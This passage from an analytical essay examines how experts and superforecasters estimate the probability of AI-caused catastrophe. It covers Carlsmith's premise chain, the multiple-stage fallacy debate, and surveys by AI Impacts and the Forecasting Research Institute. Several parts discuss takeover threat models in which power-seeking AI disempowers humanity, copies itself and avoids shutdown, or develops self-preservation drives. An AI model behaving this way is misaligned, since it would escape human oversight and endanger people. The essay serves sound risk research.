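| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated conclusion | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith had, and the last three much lower ones. Their figures imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does $1 trillion of damage by 2070, but only a 0.5% chance that it disempowers humanity.

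This panel did not face a discursive dilemma. Eighteen of its original 21 members gave a probability for every premise and for the conclusion. Only five of the eighteen thought high-impact failures were at least 50% likely, and only two thought disempowerment was. None accepted all six premises, and none accepted the conclusion. The panel would therefore have rejected the conclusion whether it voted on the premises or on the conclusion directly.

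#### Why the product and the stated conclusion differ

In May 2023, the panel's stated conclusion was five times the product of its premises. In their individual answers from 2022, thirteen of the eighteen forecasters had stated a conclusion very close to the product of their own premises, so those answers give only limited support to the idea that forecasters distrusted the product and raised it.

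The exceptions are large, however. One AI expert stated 5%, although their premises multiply to 0.007%. Another stated 15%, with premises that multiply to 0.4%. Both figures are too high to be consistent with the experts' other answers, because the first gave only a 2.4% chance that the first four premises would all hold, and the second gave a 4.1% chance to the first five. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not follow Carlsmith's path, or have read some of the conditional questions differently. A third forecaster, whom the table above includes only for the premises, answered "20% or around 0%" for the conclusion.

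These exceptions have a strong effect on means but little effect on medians.

| The eighteen complete sets of answers, 2022 | Pool each premise, then multiply | Pool the stated conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.3% | 0.25% |
| Mean | 1.1% | 2.6% |

As with the reviewers, the premises give the higher figure when medians are used, but the conclusions do when means are used. The mean of the eighteen forecasters' own products is 1.6%, so correlation between their answers explains about a third of the gap between 1.1% and 2.6%. The rest comes from people whose stated conclusion differed from their product, mainly the expert who answered 15%.

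The May 2023 medians depart from this pattern because the stated conclusion is higher than the product. Between the two rounds, the median for disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5% and the median for catastrophe fell from 76.5% to 40%, which together cut the product by about four-fifths. If those two medians had not changed while the first four moved to their new values, the product would have been 1.1%, almost the same as the stated 1%. The gap in May therefore arose because the panel's figures for the last two premises fell while its figure for the conclusion rose.

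The individual answers may explain why the median for the sixth premise could move so far. In 2022, opinions fell into two groups. Of the twenty forecasters who gave a number, eleven put it at 75% or more, seven put it at 20% or less, and two chose 50%. The median of 76.5% was at the bottom of the larger group. Four new members with low answers would have lowered it to 50%, even if nobody had changed their mind.

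The split was between experts and non-experts. The median on the sixth premise was 20% among the AI experts and 96.5% among the non-experts. Some of this gap may reflect different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone who expects AI systems to create a good future could think humanity's loss of power less bad. Very few members of such a divided group hold an opinion close to a median of 40% or 76.5%.

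This explanation is incomplete because the published table gives individual answers only for 2022. It does not show who joined later, who changed their answers, or whether those who lowered their estimates for the last two premises also raised their estimates for the conclusion.

#### A different question, a higher answer

The superforecasters also answered some questions that did not use the six premises. For one, they had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can match people at most mental work, exists by 2070. They then estimated the probability that losing control of AGI would, by 2200, drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential. Their median in May 2023 was 6%, compared with 1% for the conclusion of Carlsmith's argument.

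The two answers are compatible. The new question assumes that the technology exists, allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and covers any loss of control, whether or not it follows the six steps. The panel put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so its answers imply a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200.

One can also compare the figures by assuming in both cases that APS systems become feasible. The superforecasters gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2070, so their 1% estimate becomes 1.25%, still only about a fifth of the 6%. The longer period and the wider range of catastrophes could explain the difference, but so could the wording or the absence of a chain of premises. The panel's answers are not enough to separate these explanations, because the questions differed in all these ways at once.

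## Whether splitting an argument into steps biases the answer

Carlsmith gave each of the six steps in his argument a probability of at least 40%, but their product was about 5%. Some critics think that multiplying steps produces such low figures whatever the facts about AI. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, named this supposed error the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by listing the stages an event must pass through, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a misleadingly small number.

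His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he thought Trump had to survive six stages and had a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Trump's eventual nomination does not prove Silver wrong, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence that he was wrong, though the market prices reflected months of news that Silver lacked.

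Yudkowsky makes three charges against the method:

- People fail to condition on the earlier steps. They judge a late stage from what they believe today, not from what they would believe if every earlier stage had gone through.
- People avoid extreme probabilities. They rarely give a step 98%, even when it deserves it, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.
- People ignore other routes. The outcome may happen even if some of the listed steps do not.

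He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that a person frozen after death can one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agreed that careless use of the method can mislead, but defended the method itself. He argued that people have little to go on when they estimate something large and uncertain, and that thinking through the steps shows them what has to happen and helps them avoid the over-optimism common in planning.

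Carlsmith makes the related point that leaving a claim whole, or splitting it into very few premises, can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. In his replies to Soares, he gives the extreme example of the claim that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of that claim should break it into parts. He also points out that a bias in one method does not make another method better.

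### Conditioning on the earlier steps

A simple model of Silver's forecast shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. At the start, the forecaster gives the candidate a 50% chance of passing any given stage, but as with the coin of unknown bias described earlier, each success raises the chance of another.

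| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without conditioning | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| With conditioning | 50% | 82% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 27% |

After four successes, this forecaster would give the candidate an 81% chance of surviving the last two stages, not 25%.

Kaufman replied that he had conditioned his estimates on the earlier steps having happened. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. Yudkowsky answers that even people who know to condition their estimates don't update far enough when they only imagine the earlier steps happening.

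A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applied this to Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make most of the later obstacles smaller. With about thirty estimates, it is hard to think of every such explanation. Kaufman accepts this as a weakness of the method.

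Carlsmith's remedy is to find whatever links the steps and make it a premise. If Trump's chances depend mainly on whether he is an effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask directly whether he is one. In the model above, the candidate has a 50% chance of being strong and, if strong, a 53% chance of surviving all six stages. Multiplying these gives 27% without any difficult updating.

The link between the steps of the AI argument is less clear. Soares suggests that if the first one or two stages someone predicted come true, that person's whole picture is more likely to be right, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. Carlsmith agrees, but sees no obvious connection in the world between how hard alignment is, when the technology arrives and how well society responds. The best candidate he can think of is that a pessimist such as Yudkowsky is right about things in general.

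Conditioning can also lower a probability. If AI systems did $1 trillion of damage, that might frighten governments into acting, and disempowerment could then be less likely than it seemed before.

#### What correlations between reviewers can show

Among the nine reviewers, those who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. An original calculation from their published answers gives a positive correlation for 12 of the 15 pairs among the six premises.

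This pattern is weak evidence even of a general tendency. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would give 12 or more heads less than 2% of the time, but the 15 correlations all come from the same nine people, so they are not independent. Without Thorstad, the count falls to 11 and two of the correlations change from positive to negative.

A stronger pattern would still not show that anyone had conditioned badly. In the earlier example, one expert gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each, so the answers are perfectly correlated across the two people. Yet both experts may have conditioned correctly, if each believes that the first step has no bearing on the second. The correlation arises because they disagree about the world in general. Conversely, if all nine reviewers had forgotten to condition, and all erred by the same amount, their mistake would not have shown up in the correlations.

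Bad conditioning occurs when the probability a person gives a step while imagining that the earlier steps have happened differs from the probability they would give it if they learned that those steps had happened. The only way to measure this directly would be to question the same people before and after some of the steps come true.

### Avoiding extreme probabilities

For a claim that should get a probability of 90%, each step in a long chain has to be close to certain. The next table shows what happens when every step should get the same high probability, but the forecaster never goes above 95%.

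| Number of steps | Probability each step needs for a total of 90% | Total if the forecaster stops at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.5% | 86% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 36% |

Slightly underestimating the probability of each step therefore makes people far too confident that the conclusion is false. In the extreme case, as Soares notes, someone who gives every step about 50% will give the conclusion about 12.5% with three steps and 1.6% with six, whatever the subject.

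Only five of the reviewers' 54 answers on the premises were 95% or more, and four of those five were about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. But people who were honestly unsure would give the same answers, so the count alone cannot show a bias.

Having one person answer both a short and a long version is more informative. Soares did roughly this. His estimates for three premises gave 77%, and his quick estimates for all six gave 69%, although he was on guard against the effect and gave two of the six premises 100%. Carlsmith got about 5% from both versions, but he had tried to keep them consistent and had become used to thinking in six steps, so the match is weak evidence against a bias.

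The bias can also raise the result. If two steps should each get 1% and a cautious forecaster gives each 10%, the product rises from 0.01% to 1%. Forecasters who avoid extreme numbers make a conclusion look too unlikely when its steps are nearly certain, and too likely when they are nearly impossible. Someone who thinks AI systems have almost no chance of disempowering humanity could therefore object that the method exaggerates the risk.

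Forecasters can correct for part of this by checking their answers against one another. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and of war with China at 50% each. The chance of some war must then be more than 50%, unless the two wars would only ever happen together. Kaufman had made a similar mistake in the first version of his cryonics estimate, which had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure. He cut them back in a later version.

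### Other routes to the same outcome

The full probability of an outcome is the product of the steps plus the probability that the outcome happens in some other way.

Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimates lower bounds. Developers might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to use, or build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Systems that lack one of his three defining properties might also seek power. He allows little for such cases because he thinks almost any such story includes most of his premises. In his replies to Soares, he doubts that the missing scenarios make up close to half of the risk, and says that even if they did, his 5% would only double.

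This makes the charge the easiest of the three to answer for Carlsmith's argument, at least as an explanation of why his figure is so far from Soares's 77%. The charge matters when readers treat the two panels' conclusions as estimates of the total risk from AI. The panels were asked only about catastrophes in which all six premises are true, and the charge does not affect their conclusions as answers to that question.

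Kaufman gives a similar defence. A future doctor might revive a frozen body directly instead of scanning the brain, but he thinks this has less than a 0.1% chance of working, because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic.

### Whether catastrophe or survival needs many things to go right

A deeper objection is that Carlsmith divided the wrong outcome into steps. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts conjunctive models such as Carlsmith's, in which catastrophe requires every condition on a list, with disjunctive models such as Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough.

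Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms, as a list of ways humanity could avoid catastrophe, and again got about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares replies that this does not test the method, because avoiding catastrophe still takes only one item on the list. If people give answers near 50% for each of six items, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is pushed towards 63 in 64, which is equivalent to the 1 in 64 probability of catastrophe that the original six steps tend towards.

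Soares proposes a different test: write an argument in which survival requires several things. Humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Soares does not endorse the numbers. He wants to show that the same modest-looking procedure that gave Carlsmith a low risk would give this person a high one.

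Survival may have this form. If many companies and governments can build dangerous systems, one careless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so safety requires all of them to be careful or someone to stop the rest. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60%.

Carlsmith replies that the three things on Soares's list are not strictly necessary. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Someone who accepts the 22.5% and also puts the whole risk of catastrophe at 5% must think that humanity has a 94% chance of surviving when at least one of the three things is missing. It is more useful to ask whether that is plausible than to ask which format is fairer.

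Carlsmith also keeps the burden of proof on the argument for catastrophe because it describes a very specific future, and he suspects that most visions of that type turn out to be wrong. Soares agrees that only some arguments need many things to be true, but he thinks the argument for survival is one of them.

#### The same panel, two ways of splitting

This choice can reverse a panel's premise-based verdict, as can the changes of premises described earlier. Suppose three experts consider whether humanity will keep control of AI. They agree that it will if and only if researchers find a safe method in time and every developer is willing to use one.

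| | Safe method found in time? | Every developer willing to use one? | Humanity keeps control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | No | No |
| Expert B | No | Yes | No |
| Expert C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

The panel's verdict from these premises is that humanity keeps control. Suppose instead that the panel agrees that humanity loses control exactly when someone releases a dangerous system and nobody can stop it.

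| | Dangerous system released? | Impossible to stop? | Humanity loses control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert C | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) |

The experts hold the same views as before, but the verdict is now that humanity loses control. A vote on the conclusion gives that verdict both times.

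Splitting an outcome into necessary steps makes it easier for a panel to accept by majority votes on the premises, but makes it look less likely when people multiply cautious probabilities. If one person gives all four premises 50%, for example, the survival argument implies a 25% chance of keeping control and the catastrophe argument implies a 25% chance of losing it.

The two 25% figures are also inconsistent. Keeping and losing control are the only possibilities, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, not 50%. This person needs to change some of the answers or admit that one of the lists leaves out other routes.

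#### The opposite error

Listing many sufficient routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many necessary steps can shrink it. If each of ten independent routes has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. A forecaster who thinks 5% is too extreme and gives each route 20% will get 89%. Someone who wants a high answer can also keep adding routes.

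The routes may not be independent either. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, they will tend to fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds may be little higher than the chance that the most likely one does.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation closely associated with Yudkowsky and Soares, makes an argument of this form in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). The essay claims that AI capable of doing science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, and that this hypothesis has "a disjunctive character", because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. The argument is good if each advantage is sufficient alone. But a reader who doubts that mathematical ability carries over to practical ability in the physical world may have the same doubt about several other advantages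 on the list, and adding more items open to that doubt should not persuade them.

Arguments like this rarely include a calculation. This avoids false precision, but it also makes an inflated probability harder to notice than if they gave numbers that anyone could multiply.

### Treating each step as a range

Forecasters who are unsure what probability a step deserves can give each step a range of probabilities, draw one value per step at random, multiply the values, and repeat the process many times. This produces a distribution of probabilities for the conclusion.

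Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to deserve 30% or 90%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 60%.

| Steps that deserve only 30% | Share of draws | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 53% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 23% | 6% |
| 3 | 31% | 2% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.07% |

The median result is 2%, well below the 4.7% that comes from multiplying six averages of 60%. One low value makes the product small, and no high value can make up for it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some people conclude from results like this that the usual calculation overstates the risk.

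But the mean of all the draws is still 4.7%, because the mean of a product of independent steps equals the product of their means, however wide the ranges. The mean is also the figure to use for a bet, because if one of these draws describes the real world and nobody knows which, the conclusion has a 4.7% chance of coming true. The median describes a typical case. The risk is 2% or less in about two-thirds of the draws, and a few dangerous cases account for most of the average. This helps in deciding how much to spend on finding out which case is the real one, but it does not make the overall risk smaller.

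The calculation also depends heavily on the steps' probabilities being independent. If the right probability were either 30% for all six steps or 90% for all six, with equal chances, the mean of their product would be 27%.

Forecasters who take their ranges from a panel's answers run into this problem. If the answer for each step is drawn from a randomly chosen reviewer of Carlsmith's report, there are 531,441 possible combinations. Their mean is 5.6%, the same as the product of the average answers, so mixing reviewers discards the correlations between each reviewer's answers that doubled that figure. Mixing also lets one reviewer's very low answers affect more of the results. Thorstad is one of nine reviewers, but 21% of the combinations contain at least one of his two answers below 1%.

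Reviewers who disagree may have weighed the same evidence differently, so the range of their opinions is also not the same as the range of possible risks.

### Whether splitting helps in practice

Neither side in the original exchange offers experimental evidence. Yudkowsky gives two examples of failure, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's post on cryonics, but nobody yet knows whether cryonics works. Kaufman asks for many more examples before anyone calls the method a fallacy. He points out that companies often predict how many people will complete a process, such as an online purchase, by estimating the share who get through each stage. He says these predictions are far better than guesses about the whole process. But companies can count how many past customers got through each stage, and no such counts exist for the stages of an AI catastrophe.

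A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled in a discussion of Kaufman's reply that the top forecasters split questions into steps all the time. This suggests that good forecasters can use the method, but it does not show that splitting made them accurate. They may have succeeded for other reasons, and most of their questions concerned events much nearer than 2070.

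An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would choose many questions whose answers will soon be known and randomly assign forecasters to estimate each outcome directly, through a short chain of steps, through a long chain, or through a chain for the opposite outcome. If Yudkowsky is right, the long chains should give probabilities that are too low for the outcomes they divide into steps, and the error should grow with the number of steps. If Kaufman is right, forecasters who use chains should still be more accurate than those who estimate directly.

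## What surveys of AI experts ask, and what their answers can show

For the two panels on Carlsmith's argument, readers can see each member's answers about both the steps and the conclusion. Other surveys of AI experts have many more respondents, but most ask only about the conclusion or only about some of the steps.

### Asking about the conclusion

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them took part. According to its *FAQ*, one question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version asked for the probability that humans' inability to control AI will cause this outcome, and a third covered only the next 100 years.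 Each respondent saw one randomly chosen version, and the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal article on the survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In October 2025 AI Impacts still listed the results of its 2024 survey as coming soon.

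Random assignment lets a survey ask more questions and still estimate the median answer to each. But most questions went to only 5% to 50% of respondents, so the data for most respondents would have gaps even if AI Impacts released every answer. For example, no respondent saw more than one version of the question about AI causing the outcome, so nobody can check whether respondents would answer the versions consistently. A consistent respondent would not give the second or third version a higher probability than the first, which covers every way AI could cause the outcome and has no deadline.

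The way a survey asks for small probabilities can also greatly change the answers. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which reports on a 2022 tournament, points out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. AI Impacts notes that those who answered in odds had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It doubts that its own respondents meant tiny numbers when they wrote 5%, since many others wrote 10% or more.

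When a survey asks about many outcomes separately, the answers also leave out how likely it is that at least one will occur. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) found that 272 experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If each had exactly a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%, but if the same circumstances would cause all 24, it would be 5%.

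### Asking about the steps

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the reasons behind people's conclusions. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of these statements. In them, AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

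| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
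| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that we could turn them off and that the risks were overstated, while others saw future AI as an agent that might escape control. If people who doubt one step usually doubt the others too, a discursive dilemma is less likely, as in the most polarised of the simulated panels. But Field's map of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25, so many people could still doubt one step and accept another.

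Answers like these cannot replace probability estimates. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% agreed with both statements. They may have thought that the risk was 5%, that others put it at 50%, and that 5% was still high enough to warrant concern, but the survey did not collect probabilities.

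Some respondents may also have rejected a step without knowing the argument for it. Field found that 63% had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs will pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final goals are. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better, but lack of concern could also be why these respondents knew less, since people who find the risk implausible have less reason to read about it.

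### Linking one step to the conclusion

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that comes closer to asking about both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, whose forecasts the Institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. In the May and June 2026 wave, reported in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, which leaves AI as a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

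| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers show how much one step matters to the conclusion, but not what experts think happens between that step and the conclusion. Panelists also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each person's estimate for AI by that person's total. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. This calculation required each person's answers to both questions. The institute's published summary gives medians, and readers can't use those to work out how other answers fit together.

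Survey reports can easily confuse votes with probabilities. In the panel's first wave, forecasters estimated what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The first report presented these shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A forecaster who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 30% of the panel to call it rapid, would therefore have seemed to give rapid progress a 30% chance. Readers objected in the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the Institute corrected the report.

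### Agreeing on a step and disagreeing about the conclusion

In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI risk for what it called an adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. They read, made forecasts and debated for eight weeks. Over that time, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

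The two sides agreed about one important step. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. If a catastrophe requires such AI, these medians imply that its probability once the AI exists is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The gap is as wide as before. The main disagreements were about four other matters:

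- how long it will take AI to far exceed humans in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Moderate disagreements about several steps can produce a very large disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose these four matters were the remaining steps in a chain, and each group gave all four the same probability. The concerned group would have to assign each step about 69% to reach 23%, and the sceptics about 19% to reach 0.13%. The groups would differ by a factor of less than four on each step, but by a factor of about 170 on the conclusion. The real disagreement may be concentrated in one or two steps.

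The answers also depended on the time period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the period.

The two sides also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave them more weight, while the sceptics tended to doubt that they help to predict the future. A sceptic might therefore find each premise plausible but still distrust the conclusion, and votes on the premises would not show that doubt. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary points out that the concerned group saw survival as the outcome that depends on many steps. The first point in the group's account of its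 own views was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

### How far an event would move the conclusion

Participants also looked for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds. To say how much an event C would affect their probability for a catastrophe U, forecasters need three numbers, which must fit their current estimate:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

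Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who assigns a 25% probability to catastrophe and a 20% probability to some event. If the event happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 25%. The participant should expect learning whether the event happened to move the estimate by an average of about 7.5 percentage points, up or down.

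The best question they found for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed this approach into a method in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of that chance. A question scores highly if its answer is likely to change those estimates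 a lot. The scores below are percentages of the maximum possible.

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause many deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or other basic rights? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Must developers disable an AI that is seeking power? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Does AI pass a well-known version of the Turing test? | Forecasting platform | 0.27% |
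| Does machine intelligence reach human level? | Forecasting platform | 0.14% |

Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. The exact scores are uncertain because only eight forecasters took part, and they made quick estimates of very small probabilities. But the bottom row suggests that even when a step is essential to an argument, learning whether it happens can do little to change these forecasters' view of the conclusion, perhaps because they already expected the step to happen.

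Unlike a premise chain, a conditional tree also includes the probability of the outcome if the event does not happen, so it allows for other routes to the outcome. But asking about each event separately does not show how the events are related, which Rosenberg and colleagues list as a problem for future work.

### Where public arguments diverge

People who write survey questions decide in advance which steps of an argument to ask about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead used language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for claims that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a root if it did not depend on any other.

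| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining 4% or so of root disagreements were over definitions. In one pair, AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure leaves no second chance. These results match those of the adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides differed mainly about what AI systems will do and how society will respond.

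The method is limited because the guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts, and many of the paired speakers never debated each other. But the results show two problems with turning an argument into a list of premises. Across all AI topics, speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions. And about a third of the disagreements on existential risk depended on another disagreement, so a panel member who rejects three premises may have only one underlying objection.

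### When forecasts of one step change

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, revised its estimates several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts changed little in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly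 because of AI.

Such a change need not move the conclusion by the same factor. In their reviews of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo gave the timelines premise 77% and Lifland gave it 65%. If both raised it to 100% and changed nothing else, the product of Kokotajlo's premises would rise from 44% to 57%, and the product of Lifland's from 30% to 46%. Raising a premise that starts at probability p can multiply the product by at most 1/p. The superforecasters had given this premise 80% by May 2023, so raising it to 100% would increase their product by only a quarter.

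An earlier date could also change the probabilities of later steps. Panelists in the Institute's 2026 survey argued that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt, so those probabilities could rise. They could also fall if governments became alarmed.

A change in the probability of one premise has less effect on the probability of an outcome that can also come about in other ways. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, leaving out moderate progress, and accepts the survey's median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100, which are 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. The total risk is 3.6%. If the chance of rapid progress doubles to 40%, the total rises to 5.2%, an increase of less than half, because slow progress also carries some risk.

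### What a panel should record

A panel can avoid many of these problems by recording five things.

- The connection rule, and whether each member accepts it. Without this, a member who accepts every listed premise and rejects the conclusion may seem inconsistent when he or she is really rejecting an unstated premise.
- Whether other routes count. The questions should say whether the conclusion covers the outcome however it happens or only if every listed step holds, and should ask for the probability of other routes separately. Otherwise readers may mistake the risk from one scenario for the total risk.
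- Each member's answers to both the steps and the conclusion. If a panel asks only about the conclusion, nobody can tell which steps its members doubt. If members calculate the conclusion from their own steps, as most of Carlsmith's reviewers seem to have done, it provides no independent check. Asking a random half of the panel about the conclusion first would show whether the order matters.
- Each member's full row of answers, under a pseudonym if necessary. Averages cannot distinguish scattered doubts from the multiplication effect. The pseudonyms should stay the same from one round to the next, because averages can also hide changes of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) matched the answers of 264 people who had forecast AI's impact on a ten-point scale nine months apart. The experts' mean rose by only 0.2 points, but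 15% of the 264 had raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% had lowered it by more than one.
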